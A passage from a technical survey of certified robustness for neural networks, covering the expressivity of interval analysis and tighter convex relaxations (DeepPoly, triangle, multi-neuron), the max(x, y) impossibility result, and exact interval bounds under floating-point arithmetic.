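That weaker limit is enough for the conclusion in *Expressivity of Certified Neural Networks* that ReLU networks with one hidden layer are not universal approximators under interval analysis, because an approximator has to match the target's values as well as its signs. Suppose a continuous target equals −1 or 1 on each box of radius α in a long row, and δ = 1/4. The outputs of a δ-interval approximation at the points are then between 3/4 and 5/4 in absolute value, and its interval bounds on each box extend at most 1/4 beyond the target's value. The slope of P therefore rises by at least 3/2 around each inner point labelled −, but the bounds limit the total slope of P's active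 neurons at any such point to at most 1/(2α). Both conditions cannot hold if the row is long enough.

### A second layer and other activations

With a second hidden layer, ReLU networks avoid the accumulation even with outputs of exactly −1 and 1. The extra layer lets a neuron's contribution stop growing. The function

t(z) = 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(z))

rises from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. Put one such step in each gap between neighbouring boxes, so that it completes its rise before the next box begins. The network −1 + 2t₁ − 2t₂ + 2t₃ − …, where tᵢ is the step in the i-th gap, then switches between −1 and 1. Every step is constant on every box, so interval analysis is exact there and certifies the whole row at any α below 1. Nine points take eight steps, or 16 ReLUs.

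Mirman and colleagues remark that their theorems extend trivially to any monotone bounded activation. This is plausible for the three-point limit, because a continuous monotone activation takes the same value at two inputs only if it is constant between them, so the midpoint argument for ReLU still works. The remark cannot be right for the one-hidden-layer limit. An activation that rises from 0 to 1 between two flat stretches is monotone and bounded, and it computes each step t in the construction above with a single neuron. A network of such neurons therefore certifies any number of alternating points with one hidden layer.

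Mirman and colleagues note that their theorems do not apply in the same form to activations that both fall and rise, such as absolute value. Interval analysis can bound |x| exactly when it treats it as one operation, so the network 1 − |x| with a single absolute-value neuron has the interval output [1 − ε, 1] on [−ε, ε]. All three points now have certificates at every radius below 1. The ReLU version computes the same function but splits |x| into ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and interval analysis bounds the two parts separately, without accounting for the fact that they cannot both be positive.

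The induction fails at its first step. Absolute value maps −1 and 1 to the same output but maps no number strictly between them to that output, so no suitable M exists.

Each absolute value folds the line in half, so stacking them extends this method to longer rows of points. The network 1 − ||x| − 2| certifies the five points −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, with alternating labels starting from −, at every radius below 1. A third absolute value gives 1 − |||x| − 4| − 2|, which does the same for nine points. Interval analysis loses no precision on these networks because each layer has only one neuron. With several neurons per layer, it can lose precision when adding neurons that depend on the same input, because it treats them as unrelated.

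appliedAI's *Boosting certified robustness of l infinity distance nets* contrasts the interval limit with a positive result that also holds in higher dimensions, for networks whose neurons compute the l∞ distance between their input and a stored point. If the data are suitably separated, a shallow network of this kind with one neuron per training example can reach 100% robust accuracy. With a single input, such a neuron computes |x − w| for a stored number w, which is again an absolute value. Moving the input by at most ε changes the distance by at most ε, so a large enough lead for the correct class proves robustness without layer-by-layer intervals.

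In preliminary experiments, Mirman and colleagues also replaced ReLU with absolute value and similar activations, but the networks were no easier to train or certify. They suspect that a more general theorem explains this, relating the difficulty of finding a certifiable network to how well the proof method can represent relations between variables.

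## 2023–2026: which functions allow exact bounds, under intervals and tighter relaxations

Other proof methods keep more information than intervals about how variables are related. In 2024 Baader and colleagues worked out which functions each common method can bound exactly. For functions of one input, the tighter methods avoid the limits that Mirman and colleagues had found for intervals, but no method that relaxes each ReLU separately can exactly bound the two-input function max(x, y).

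The functions in question are continuous and piecewise linear (CPWL), the kind that ReLU networks compute. A proof method can express such a function f exactly if some finite ReLU network meets two conditions:

- The network encodes f, so the two agree at every input.
- On every box, the bounds that the method computes for the network equal the true minimum and maximum of f.

Unlike the 2020 universal approximation theorem, this definition allows no error δ in the values or the bounds.

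### Five ways to relax a ReLU

If the sign of a ReLU's input v is known, we know whether the ReLU outputs v or 0. The difficult ReLUs are the unstable ones, whose input can range from some l < 0 to some u > 0. Each method replaces an unstable ReLU with a convex set that contains all its possible input-output pairs.

- **Intervals** keep only the fact that the output lies between 0 and u. They lose the connection between the output and v.
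- **DeepPoly-0** bounds the output from above by the straight line u(v − l)/(u − l), which joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. From below it uses the line 0.
- **DeepPoly-1** has the same upper line, but its lower line is v. The practical method, DeepPoly, chooses between the two lower lines for each neuron.
- **The triangle relaxation** uses the upper line and both lower lines. The three lines enclose the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU's graph, so no method that relaxes each ReLU separately can be tighter.
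- **Multi-neuron relaxations** bound several ReLUs in a layer jointly. They can record, for example, that two neurons are never large at the same input.

All of these except intervals also pass on weighted sums exactly, as linear expressions instead of numbers, so they give exactly 0 for x − x.

Baader and colleagues obtain the following results for functions of one input. "Yes" means the method can express every function in the class exactly, and "no" means it cannot do so for at least one.

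| Method | Monotone and convex | Monotone | Convex | All CPWL functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | yes | yes | no | no |
| DeepPoly-0 and DeepPoly-1 | yes | yes | yes | open |
| Triangle | yes | yes | yes | open |
| Multi-neuron, whole layer | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Both "no" entries follow from the non-invertibility theorem of Mirman and colleagues, which rules out exact interval bounds for |x|.

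### Monotone functions: a sum of steps

Interval analysis handles monotone functions, which never decrease or never increase, well, but not with every network. For example, one such function is 0 up to x = 0, rises linearly to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. The obvious network for it is ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), where the second neuron cancels the slope of the first. For inputs in [0, 2], interval analysis gives [0, 2] − [0, 1] = [−1, 2], although the true range is [0, 1].

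The nested step from the two-layer network for alternating points avoids this problem. In its general form, rising from 0 at x₀ to a height β at x₁, it is

φ(x) = β − ReLU(β − β/(x₁ − x₀) · ReLU(x − x₀)).

Its interval bounds are exact because x occurs only once. For β = 1, x₀ = 0 and x₁ = 1, the input box [0, 2] gives [0, 2] after the inner ReLU, [−1, 1] after subtraction from 1, and [0, 1] after both the outer ReLU and the final step.

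Any nondecreasing CPWL function is its starting value plus one step for each rising linear piece. Suppose f climbs from 0 to 2 on [0, 1], stays at 2 on [1, 2] and climbs to 3 on [2, 3]. It is the sum of a step of height 2 and a step of height 1. On the box [0.5, 2.5], the intervals of these steps are [1, 2] and [0, 0.5], which add up to [1, 2.5]. This is the exact range of f, since f(0.5) = 1 and f(2.5) = 2.5.

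Adding the intervals is exact because every step is lowest at the left end of the box and highest at the right end, so one input attains all the minima and another attains all the maxima. The tents in the grid construction and the bad network for the descending ramp lacked this property. For a falling function, the step network works with its sign reversed.

### Convex functions: one network or many

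A convex function may fall and then rise, so its ReLUs can reach their maxima at different inputs. The tighter methods can handle this because their upper bounds are lines in x, whose slopes can cancel. For |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) on [−1, 1], the two upper lines are (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2. They sum to 1, which is the true maximum, while interval analysis gives an upper bound of 2.

The same cancellation removes the three-point limit. Interval analysis certifies the network 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) at the middle point only up to radius 1/2. DeepPoly and the triangle relaxation give the network's exact lower bound of 1 − ε on [−ε, ε], so they certify all three points at every radius below 1.

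DeepPoly and the triangle relaxation can both express every convex function of one input, but the triangle relaxation is less demanding about the weights. Consider the function f that falls from 3 at x = −1 to 1 at x = 0, stays at 1 until x = 1/2, and rises to 3 at x = 1. It has two bends. A network with one hidden layer can put one ReLU at each bend, and each ReLU can switch on either to the right or to the left of its bend. A linear term makes up the difference. This gives four networks that encode f, and their bounds on [−1, 1] are:

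| Network | Intervals | DeepPoly-0 | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 2·ReLU(−x) + 4·ReLU(x − 1/2) | [1, 5] | [1, 3] | [1, 3] |
| 1 − 2x + 2·ReLU(x) + 4·ReLU(x − 1/2) | [−1, 7] | [−1, 3] | [1, 3] |
| −1 + 2x + 2·ReLU(x) + 4·ReLU(1/2 − x) | [−3, 9] | [−3, 3] | [1, 3] |
| −1 + 4x + 2·ReLU(−x) + 4·ReLU(1/2 − x) | [−5, 11] | [−5, 3] | [1, 3] |

The true range is [1, 3]. DeepPoly-0 replaces each unstable ReLU with 0 when it computes the lower bound, so only the linear term remains. The bound is exact only in the first network, which has no linear term because both ReLUs open away from the flat piece.

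The triangle relaxation is exact on all four. The triangle is the convex hull of a single ReLU's graph, meaning the smallest convex set that contains it. For any convex function on an interval, this hull is the region between the function and the straight line joining its endpoints. When we add convex functions of the same input, their lines add up to the line for the sum, so their hulls add up to the hull of the sum. This applies here because all the ReLUs have positive weights, which keeps each term convex.

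A function with k bends has 2^k such networks. Baader and colleagues prove that the triangle relaxation is exact for all of them, whereas DeepPoly-0 is exact for only one, so they call the triangle relaxation's solution space exponentially larger. For a function with 20 bends and a flat piece, the triangle relaxation is exact for 1,048,576 networks and DeepPoly-0 for one. If a convex function has a lowest point but no flat piece, as |x| does, DeepPoly-0 needs two ReLUs at that point. DeepPoly-1 can express the same functions as DeepPoly-0, because replacing every ReLU(x) with x + ReLU(−x) turns the bounds of one into those of the other.

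The count suggests that an optimiser would find suitable weights more easily under the triangle relaxation. But it covers only networks that encode functions of a single input, with one hidden layer and one or two ReLUs per bend. It is weak evidence of how many suitable sets of weights a deep image classifier has.

### Functions that are neither monotone nor convex

If a function's slope both increases and decreases, a network with one hidden layer needs negative as well as positive weights on its ReLUs, and the argument about adding hulls fails. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) illustrates the problem with the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), which always outputs 0. For x in [−1, 1], intervals give the output bounds [−1, 1]. The triangle relaxation gives [−1/2, 1/2], because at x = 0 it allows each ReLU to output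 anything from 0 to 1/2, independently of the other. A joint relaxation of the two neurons includes the constraint that their outputs are equal, so it gives exactly 0.

A joint relaxation of a whole layer is exact for every network with one hidden layer. The output of such a network is a linear function of the layer's values, and a linear function on a convex hull reaches its minimum and maximum at points of the original set, which here are values the layer actually takes. Since one hidden layer can encode any CPWL function of one input, this proves the last row of the table.

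Baader and colleagues leave open whether DeepPoly or the triangle relaxation can express all CPWL functions of one input. The loose bounds on ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) do not settle this, because the constant network 0 encodes the same function and has exact bounds.

### The larger of two numbers

With two inputs, the question has a clear answer for all methods that relax each ReLU separately. The function max(x, y) is convex, and it never decreases when x or y increases. Bounding it on a box takes no effort at all: its minimum is at the lower left corner and its maximum at the upper right corner. A single ReLU is enough to compute it:

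max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y).

On the unit square [0, 1]², the true maximum is 1. The difference x − y ranges from −1 to 1, so the ReLU is unstable.

| Method | Upper bound on ReLU(x − y) | Upper bound on max(x, y) |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 1 | 2 |
| DeepPoly and triangle | (x − y + 1)/2 | 3/2 |
| Joint relaxation that includes y | 1 − y | 1 |

The triangle relaxation bounds the ReLU above by (x − y + 1)/2. Adding y gives (x + y + 1)/2, which is 3/2 at the corner (1, 1). The ReLU's input v = x − y is 0 there, so its true output is 0, but the triangle allows outputs up to 1/2. The triangle depends on x and y only through v, so it does not capture that v can be positive only when y is below 1.

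The joint bound 1 − y uses this information. Since x is at most 1, x − y is at most 1 − y, and 1 − y is never negative, so ReLU(x − y) is at most 1 − y. Adding y gives an upper bound of 1. Mao and colleagues point out that grouping neurons is not enough by itself. An early multi-neuron method, k-ReLU, uses only unstable neurons and their own inputs. This network has only one unstable neuron, so k-ReLU reduces to the triangle relaxation and also gives 3/2.

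Perhaps a different network for the same function has better bounds. On the unit square alone, one does. Clipping the output at 1 gives the network

1 − ReLU(1 − y − ReLU(x − y)),

which still equals max(x, y) on the whole square. Even interval analysis is exact there: the expression inside the outer ReLU lies in [−1, 1], so the output lies in [0, 1]. On the smaller square [0, 1/2]², however, interval analysis again gives [0, 1], although the maximum is now 1/2. The clip is set for one box and does not help on smaller ones.

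Baader and colleagues prove that for every finite ReLU network that computes max(x, y), the triangle relaxation gives inexact bounds on some box. The result also holds for intervals and DeepPoly, because they are never tighter than the triangle relaxation.

### Why zooming in defeats every network

The proof takes any finite ReLU network that computes max(x, y) and restricts it to a small square. The network's ReLUs switch on and off along finitely many line segments. Some of these segments lie on the line x = y, where max has its bend, and the others meet that line at only finitely many points. So some point on the line has a small square around it that none of the other segments enter. Inside this square, every ReLU is always on, always off, or switches exactly at x = y. If the square is small enough, the computed bounds also show which ReLUs never switch, because bounds become exact as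 a box shrinks to a point.

Write z = x − y. ReLUs that never switch are linear in the square, so they can be merged with the surrounding weighted sums. For the others, two simplifications are available:

- A weighted sum of ReLUs that all switch at z = 0 equals γz + α·ReLU(z) for some constants γ and α.
- A ReLU applied to γz + α·ReLU(z) is again an expression of this form, with different constants.

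Neither simplification widens the triangle bounds. Applied layer by layer, they reduce the whole network, inside the square, to a linear function plus a multiple of ReLU(x − y). Since this reduced network must equal max(x, y) on both sides of the line x = y, it is y + ReLU(x − y), the network from the example. The triangle relaxation therefore gives the original network an upper bound of at least p + 3s/2 on any square [p, p + s]² in this region, while the true maximum is p + s.

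Extra neurons can make these squares smaller but cannot eliminate them. The theorem is still compatible with the universal approximation theorem of 2020, because the unavoidable error on such a square is s/2, which is below any given δ if s is small enough.

The failure can also occur when the perturbation set has no corners. On the Euclidean disk of radius 1/2 around (1/2, 1/2), the maximum of max(x, y) is still 1, but the triangle upper bound for y + ReLU(x − y) is (1 + √2)/2 ≈ 1.21.

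Since max(x, y) is both monotone and convex, the triangle relaxation cannot express all functions in any of the four classes once there are two or more inputs. Many individual functions can still be bounded exactly. If all of a network's weights are non-negative, every neuron is non-decreasing in every input, so all neurons reach their maxima at the same corner of the box and interval analysis is exact. A ReLU network therefore needs at least one negative weight to compute max(x, y), even though the function itself never decreases.

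The theorem is about values on every box, not labels. Baader and colleagues do not give a version of the three-point limit for the triangle relaxation.

### The barrier for joint relaxations

A joint relaxation bounds max(x, y) exactly and can do the same for any network with one hidden layer. Mao and colleagues prove that relaxing each layer as tightly as possible is not enough to bound deep networks exactly. They consider the tightest relaxation that works one layer at a time, which they call P₁. For each layer, P₁ takes the convex hull of all input-output pairs, however many neurons the layer has. Practical multi-neuron methods such as k-ReLU are looser versions of P₁.

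**Theorem (one layer at a time).** For every convex polytope of inputs and every T > 0, some ReLU network has a P₁ lower bound at least T below its true minimum, and another has a P₁ upper bound at least T above its true maximum.

(A convex polytope is a convex set with flat faces, such as a box. It has to contain more than one point, or there would be nothing to relax.)

Their construction needs only one input. Let x range over [−1, 1], and let the first hidden layer compute

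u₁ = ReLU(x + 1) and u₂ = ReLU(x).

As x increases, the point (u₁, u₂) moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0), turns, and continues to (2, 1). For T = 1, the rest of the network computes

2·|u₁ − 1| + 2·|u₂ − 1/2|,

with each absolute value written as a sum of two ReLUs. On the bent path, this expression is never less than 1. But the convex hull of the path is a triangle that also contains (1, 1/2), halfway between the two ends. The expression is 0 at this point. P₁ cannot exclude the point, because the constraints it adds for later layers do not refer to x, so the lower bound is 0 instead of 1. Replacing the factor 2 by 2T makes the error T.

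This network computes the function in the table of four networks, where the function falls from 3 to 1, stays flat, and rises to 3. The triangle relaxation is exact on all four, and interval analysis gives the correct lower bound of 1 on the first. So interval analysis, the crudest method, gives a better lower bound on the first network than the tightest layer-by-layer method gives on this one. The barrier applies to individual networks, so a function with inexact bounds on one network may have exact bounds on another.

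An earlier version of the paper reached the opposite conclusion, that joint relaxations of single layers are complete verifiers. Its proof assumed that a ReLU layer maps every convex polytope to a convex polytope. The bent path is a counterexample, since the layer maps a straight segment to a non-convex set.

Relaxing several layers together does not remove the barrier. Suppose a method can compute the exact convex hull over any group of consecutive layers, up to a fixed fraction of the network's depth.

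**Theorem (several layers at a time).** For every fraction below 1 and every T > 0, this method gives some ReLU network a lower bound at least T below its true minimum, and gives another an upper bound at least T above its true maximum.

The proof takes the previous network and inserts layers that pass their input on unchanged. These layers separate the bent path from the rest of the network, so that no group of layers connects the two. Mao and colleagues count weighted sums and ReLUs as separate layers, so the example network has five. For a method that covers 99% of the depth, their formula requires 600 layers, 595 of which do nothing. Such a network is artificial, and a well-designed verifier would delete the idle layers first. The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but it does not show that networks from ordinary training have this problem.

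The result extends beyond ReLU. When the relaxation handles one layer at a time, the result holds for every continuous activation that is not a polynomial. When it handles several layers together, the result holds for the sigmoid, tanh and some others. For these, the proof replaces the idle layers with active ones that preserve the misleading midpoint. The computed interval can also be any number of times wider than the true range.

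These theorems differ from the hardness results for range approximation, which assume P ≠ NP and limit polynomial-time methods. Even with unlimited time for each layer, P₁ still gives an inexact bound. Only a method that handles all layers in one step is always exact, and computing the convex hull of a whole network amounts to solving the original problem.

### Exact bounds through extra neurons

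Mao and colleagues offer two ways to make P₁ complete. One of them changes the network without changing its function on the given inputs.

**Theorem (added neurons).** For every ReLU network f and every convex polytope X of inputs, there is a network g that equals f on X and whose P₁ bounds on X are exact.

The proof clips the output to its true range. If m and M are the minimum and maximum of f on X, then g is

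g(x) = m + ReLU(f(x) − m) − ReLU(f(x) − M).

This adds two ReLUs per output. For f(x) between m and M, the first ReLU gives f(x) − m and the second gives 0, so g(x) = f(x). P₁ relaxes the two new ReLUs jointly, so it bounds their difference between 0 and M − m however loose the bounds on f are. The bounds on g are therefore exactly m and M. Because a ReLU network can encode any CPWL function, the theorem also implies that every such function has a network with exact P₁ bounds on X.

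Mao and colleagues present this as something that no relaxation of separate neurons can achieve, and contrast it with the impossibility result for max(x, y). The two results do not have the same requirements. The impossibility result demands one network with exact bounds on every box, whereas here the input set X is fixed in advance and the network may depend on it. Under the weaker requirement, plain intervals succeed as well. It is enough to nest the two ReLUs:

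g(x) = M − ReLU(M − m − ReLU(f(x) − m)).

If interval analysis gives f the bounds [L, U], soundness guarantees that L ≤ m and U ≥ M. It then bounds the inner ReLU by [0, U − m], the outer ReLU by [0, M − m], and the output by exactly [m, M]. The clipped network for max(x, y) on the unit square is an example. This theorem therefore does not separate joint relaxations from intervals.

The network y + ReLU(x − y) computes max(x, y), and the joint relaxation gives exact bounds for it on every box without any clipping. No network computing max(x, y) achieves this under the triangle relaxation. The advantage extends to the maximum of d inputs, which a network can compute by taking the maximum of x₁ and x₂, comparing the result with x₃, and continuing through the remaining inputs. Each intermediate maximum depends on none of the remaining inputs, so its range and theirs form a box again, and no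 precision is lost. Neither result determines whether every CPWL function of several inputs has a network with exact joint bounds on every box.

Clipping is also hard to use in practice, because one has to know m and M before adding the neurons, and these are the numbers a verifier is supposed to find. Approximating them is NP-hard in general. A classifier would also need different clipping levels for the boxes around different images, but its weights are the same for all of them.

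### Exact bounds through splitting

The other way to make P₁ complete is to divide the input set without changing the network. In the bent-path example, we can split [−1, 1] at 0. On [−1, 0], the point (u₁, u₂) moves along a straight segment from (0, 0) to (1, 0), and on [0, 1] it moves along another from (1, 0) to (2, 1). A segment is its own convex hull, so neither hull contains the misleading point (1, 1/2). P₁ therefore gives the exact range [1, 3] on both halves.

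Mao and colleagues prove this in general. If the input polytope can be divided into convex pieces on which the values at every layer form a convex polytope, then P₁ is exact on each piece. The smallest lower bound and the largest upper bound across the pieces then give the exact range on the whole set. Such a division always exists, because on a piece where no ReLU switches, every layer is linear and maps polytopes to polytopes.

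Many complete verifiers already use branch and bound, which picks an unstable ReLU, splits the problem into one piece where it is on and one where it is off, and repeats this until the bounds are good enough. With better bounds, it can stop earlier. Mao and colleagues compare the worst-case number of pieces left at the end, over all orders in which the procedure might pick the ReLUs. This number is never larger with P₁ than with a relaxation that treats each neuron separately.

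P₁ can need far fewer pieces than a relaxation that treats neurons separately. For the maximum of d inputs on [0, 1]^d, P₁ is exact without any splitting, so it needs one piece. With the separate relaxation, splitting on whether x₁ or x₂ is larger leaves two problems, each of which is to find the maximum of d − 1 numbers. The bounds become exact only when one number is left, so the procedure ends with 2^(d−1) pieces, which is 512 for ten inputs and more than 500 million for 30.

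This comparison counts pieces and leaves out running time. Joint relaxations take much more computation per piece, and taking the exact convex hull of a wide layer may be impractical. For the maximum function, the extra computation is clearly worthwhile, because the number of joint constraints grows only in proportion to d.

### What exactness can explain about accuracy

By 2024, certified networks were still much less accurate than ordinary ones, and Baader and colleagues asked whether convex relaxations themselves were responsible. The results for one input seem to support this for intervals, which cannot express |x| with exact bounds, while DeepPoly and the triangle relaxation can. But images have thousands of inputs, and with two or more, the triangle relaxation's advantage is less clear, because it cannot express even the simple function max(x, y) exactly. Inexact bounds alone therefore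 cannot explain a deficit that only interval-certified networks have.

Intervals and the triangle relaxation still differ in the size of their errors. On a box of radius ε centred on the line x = y, the upper bound for y + ReLU(x − y) is too high by 2ε with intervals and by ε with the triangle relaxation, or about 0.063 and 0.031 at ε = 8/255. Either method can certify a prediction despite this error if the correct class leads by a large enough margin. These approximation errors can accumulate in a deep network, and may well accumulate faster with intervals, but the theorems on exactness do not measure the difference.

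Baader and colleagues suggest that training with a more precise relaxation gives the optimiser more usable networks of the same size to choose from, and could produce better networks if researchers solved the harder optimisation problems it creates. Their evidence is the larger solution space for convex functions of one input, so the claim is only a hypothesis for image classifiers. For several inputs, they recommend multi-neuron and non-convex methods. Mao and colleagues note that researchers in certified training already verify finished networks with multi-neuron relaxations but do not yet train with them.

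At the time, all the leading training methods that Baader and colleagues list were built on intervals, even though intervals are the least expressive relaxation in their table. Training with tighter relaxations had consistently given worse results, apparently because the tighter bounds are harder to optimise.

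## 2025–2026: exact interval bounds in floating-point arithmetic

The theorems so far assume exact arithmetic on real numbers. Computers round the result of each operation to one of a finite set of values, called floating-point numbers (floats). *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves that for networks that use floats, interval bounds can match any rounded target function exactly. The three-point limit therefore does not carry over to floats, although the networks in the proof are far too large to build.

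### Rounding and soundness

A float has a sign, a fraction and an exponent, as in scientific notation. The common format float32 uses 23 bits for the fraction and 8 for the exponent. Neighbouring values are 2⁻²³ apart just above 1 and 2 apart just above 2²⁴. By default, the computer rounds to the nearest float, and in a tie it picks the one whose last fraction bit is 0.

*Expressive Power of ReLU and Step Networks under Floating-Point Operations* (2024) introduces the problem using the expression (1/δ) · (1 + δ − 1), which equals 1 in exact arithmetic. In float32 with δ = 2⁻²⁵, the sum 1 + δ rounds to 1, so the result is 0.

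The same effect can invalidate a certificate. Take the network y = 2²⁵ · ((x + 1) − 1) and let x lie between 2⁻²⁵ and 2⁻²⁴. There are three ways to calculate the interval bounds:

| Arithmetic for the bounds | x + 1 | Minus 1 | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | [1 + 2⁻²⁵, 1 + 2⁻²⁴] | [2⁻²⁵, 2⁻²⁴] | [1, 2] |
| Rounded to nearest | [1, 1] | [0, 0] | [0, 0] |
| Rounded outward | [1, 1 + 2⁻²³] | [0, 2⁻²³] | [0, 4] |

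A verifier using exact arithmetic would certify that y is always above 1/2, but the float32 network outputs 0 on the whole box. The network is artificial, but *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) presents efficient techniques for finding inputs on which two verifiers are unsound for this reason.

Outward rounding, which rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, gives an interval that contains both the exact and the computed outputs. The computed output also depends on the order of operations. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, which is 0 in double precision, whereas 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 is 1. *TAO* (2025) lists changes in the order of additions among the reasons why deployed networks do not always compute in the same way. The verifier GPUPoly, described in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*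 (2020), therefore widens the terms of every sum by one float as well as rounding outward. Soundness in floating point doubles GPUPoly's memory use and more than doubles the number of operations.

Hwang and colleagues compute interval bounds by rounding to nearest, the method in the middle row. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so these bounds contain every value the network computes, provided the network rounds in the same way and adds in the same order. They may not contain the exact real-number result.

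### The theorem and its conditions

Let f be any function from m real inputs to one real output. It does not have to be continuous. Let f̂ be its rounded version, which takes floats as inputs and returns the float nearest to f(x). The theorem of Hwang and colleagues says that some floating-point network n satisfies

n#(B) = [min f̂ on B, max f̂ on B]

for every box B of floats between −1 and 1. No tolerance δ appears. When B is a single point, the equation becomes n(x) = f̂(x), so the network also computes the rounded target exactly.

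The bounds are exact only over floats, so the theorem gives no information about f between neighbouring floats. For example, if f is 0 at every float and 1 everywhere else, then f̂ and the network's bounds are 0 everywhere.

The number format must have at least five exponent bits and between three and 2^(e−1) fraction bits, where e is the number of exponent bits. Float16, bfloat16, float32 and float64 all meet these conditions. Hwang and colleagues add that for ReLU the theorem holds in two common 8-bit formats that do not meet them.

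The activation has to meet three conditions:

- It returns exactly 0 at some float c₁ and a value K of moderate size at another float c₂, and stays between 0 and K for all inputs between them. The size of K must lie roughly between half the format's rounding error at 1 and 5/4.
- Some pair of neighbouring floats, η and η⁺, separates its outputs. Everything up to η gives at most the output at η, and everything from η⁺ onward gives at least the output at η⁺, which is strictly larger. The reverse order is also allowed.
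- Its output does not move away from these two values too quickly.

ReLU, LeakyReLU, GELU, ELU, Mish, softplus, sigmoid and tanh all qualify if the software returns the float nearest to the true value of the activation. In floating point, the sigmoid rounds to exactly 0 for very negative inputs. In exact arithmetic it never reaches 0, so the earlier proof for squashable activations needed thinner slices.

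Not all squashable activations qualify. One example is an activation that is constant over the range of finite floats and rises only beyond it. The real-number theorem holds for this activation, but a floating-point network with at least one layer of it cannot give different outputs for 0 and the smallest positive float.

### A step made by rounding

The 2020 construction fails in floating-point arithmetic because of rounding. Its network for the minimum of x and y computes half the difference between x + y and |x − y|. In float32, with x = 1 and y = 2⁻²⁵, x + y and |x − y| both round to 1, so the network returns 0 instead of 2⁻²⁵. (Hwang and colleagues report a result of 0 for y = 2⁻²⁴, but their rounding rule gives 2⁻²⁵, which is still not the minimum.) The construction for squashable activations can also fail, because it multiplies by numbers that can exceed the largest float.

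The new proof starts by constructing two threshold networks for each float z between −1 and 1. One outputs K if x ≤ z and 0 otherwise, and the other outputs K if x ≥ z and 0 otherwise.

Rounding can create such a jump without any help from an activation. In a format with three fraction bits, floats between 256 and 512 are 32 apart. For a float x between 0 and 32, compute

(x + 256) − 256.

If x is at most 16, the sum rounds to 256 and the result is 0. From the next float, 18, onward, the sum rounds to 288 and the result is 32. Interval analysis is exact on this step because x occurs only once.

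Hwang and colleagues combine this kind of rounding with the activation. A weighted sum first sends z and the next float to opposite sides of the gap between η and η⁺. Further layers bring the values on each side closer together, until those on one side all round to η and those on the other all round to η⁺. The last layers map these two values to c₁ and c₂, where the activation returns 0 and K.

The theorem therefore holds even for the identity activation, which returns its input unchanged. In exact arithmetic, a network with this activation can only compute a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. Hwang and colleagues also prove that programs using only floating-point addition, multiplication and constants can reproduce every terminating program that takes finite floats and returns finite or infinite ones.

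### From thresholds to exact bounds

The rest of the proof resembles the slice-and-bump construction in the real-number theorem. To test whether an input lies in a given box, the network checks two thresholds per coordinate and then checks that every coordinate passes. Counting the passes one by one can fail because of rounding. In bfloat16, which has seven fraction bits, repeatedly adding 1 stops increasing the sum at 256, because 257 rounds back to 256. When there are many coordinates, the construction therefore checks them in groups and then combines the results.

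The network for an arbitrary set S of inputs adds up the outputs of the tests for all boxes inside S and applies another threshold. The number of boxes can be enormous, but the sum does not overflow, because each term is so small that once the sum has grown a little, rounding leaves it unchanged when more terms are added.

The final network stacks one such set for each output level. Suppose f̂ takes the values 2, 5 and 3 at three neighbouring inputs. Writing 1[...] for 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, we have

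f̂(x) = 2 · 1[f̂(x) ≥ 2] + 1 · 1[f̂(x) ≥ 3] + 2 · 1[f̂(x) ≥ 5].

On the box containing the last two inputs, the first two conditions always hold and the third holds at only one of them. The conditions' intervals are [1, 1], [1, 1] and [0, 1], so the output interval is [3, 5], the exact range. The actual construction uses every float up to the maximum as a level, with weights that make each partial sum round to the next level.

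In the real-number construction, errors came from slices that f only partly filled and from inputs on the sloping edge of a bump. In floating-point arithmetic, neither error occurs, because every possible output is itself a level and no inputs lie between neighbouring floats. Having finitely many floats is enough for this, so a ReLU network in exact arithmetic could also have exact bounds on every box of floats if all its slopes were in the gaps between neighbouring floats. Rounding mainly makes the proof harder, although it also produces the steps when the activation function cannot.

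### Where the three-point argument fails

The three labelled points, divided by 4 to fit between −1 and 1, become −1/2, 0 and 1/2, with labels −, + and −. Their boxes meet at ±1/4 as the radius approaches 1/4. In exact arithmetic, any network certified at every smaller radius must therefore, by continuity, equal 0 at both −1/4 and 1/4.

The continuity step is the first to fail for floats. With three fraction bits, the floats around 1/4 are 15/64, 16/64 and 18/64. For every radius below 1/4, the floats in the middle box are at most 15/64, and those in the box around 1/2 are at least 18/64. A network can output 1 at 15/64 and −1 at the next float, 16/64, without ever outputting 0 in between. Since the boxes stop gaining floats before they meet, interval analysis can certify one network at all three points for every radius below 1/4.

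The non-invertibility theorem, on which the rest of the argument relies, also fails. By the floating-point theorem, some network computes |x| with exact bounds on every box. It outputs 1/4 at both −1/4 and 1/4, but its bounds on every box strictly between them stay below 1/4. The original proof assumed that multiplying by a non-zero constant never gives two inputs the same output. In floating point, multiplying either 0 or the smallest positive float by 1/4 gives 0, and no box lies strictly between these two neighbours.

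For classifiers, Hwang and colleagues prove that if some classifier is robust at radius ε on a set D of inputs, then a floating-point network makes the same predictions on D and interval analysis certifies all of them. Like the real-number version, the theorem assumes that a robust classifier exists, but it does not require that classifier to lead by any margin. The network's target is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others throughout the box of radius ε around each input. The written proof imposes this target around every possible input, not just those in D, which would force a single class everywhere unless ε is tiny. Restricting the target to the boxes around D repairs the proof.

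### Network size

For a fixed format, activation and number of inputs, the network's depth does not depend on the target function. The number of neurons is the problem, because the construction uses a test for every box in every level set. The table gives the number of possible boxes for several formats.

| Format | Floats from −1 to 1 | Boxes, one input | Boxes, ten inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 bits (5 exponent, 3 fraction) | 241 | 29,161 | 4.4 × 10⁴⁴ |
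| float16 | 30,721 | 4.7 × 10⁸ | 5.5 × 10⁸⁶ |
| bfloat16 | 32,513 | 5.3 × 10⁸ | 1.7 × 10⁸⁷ |
| float32 | 2,130,706,433 | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ | 3.6 × 10¹⁸³ |

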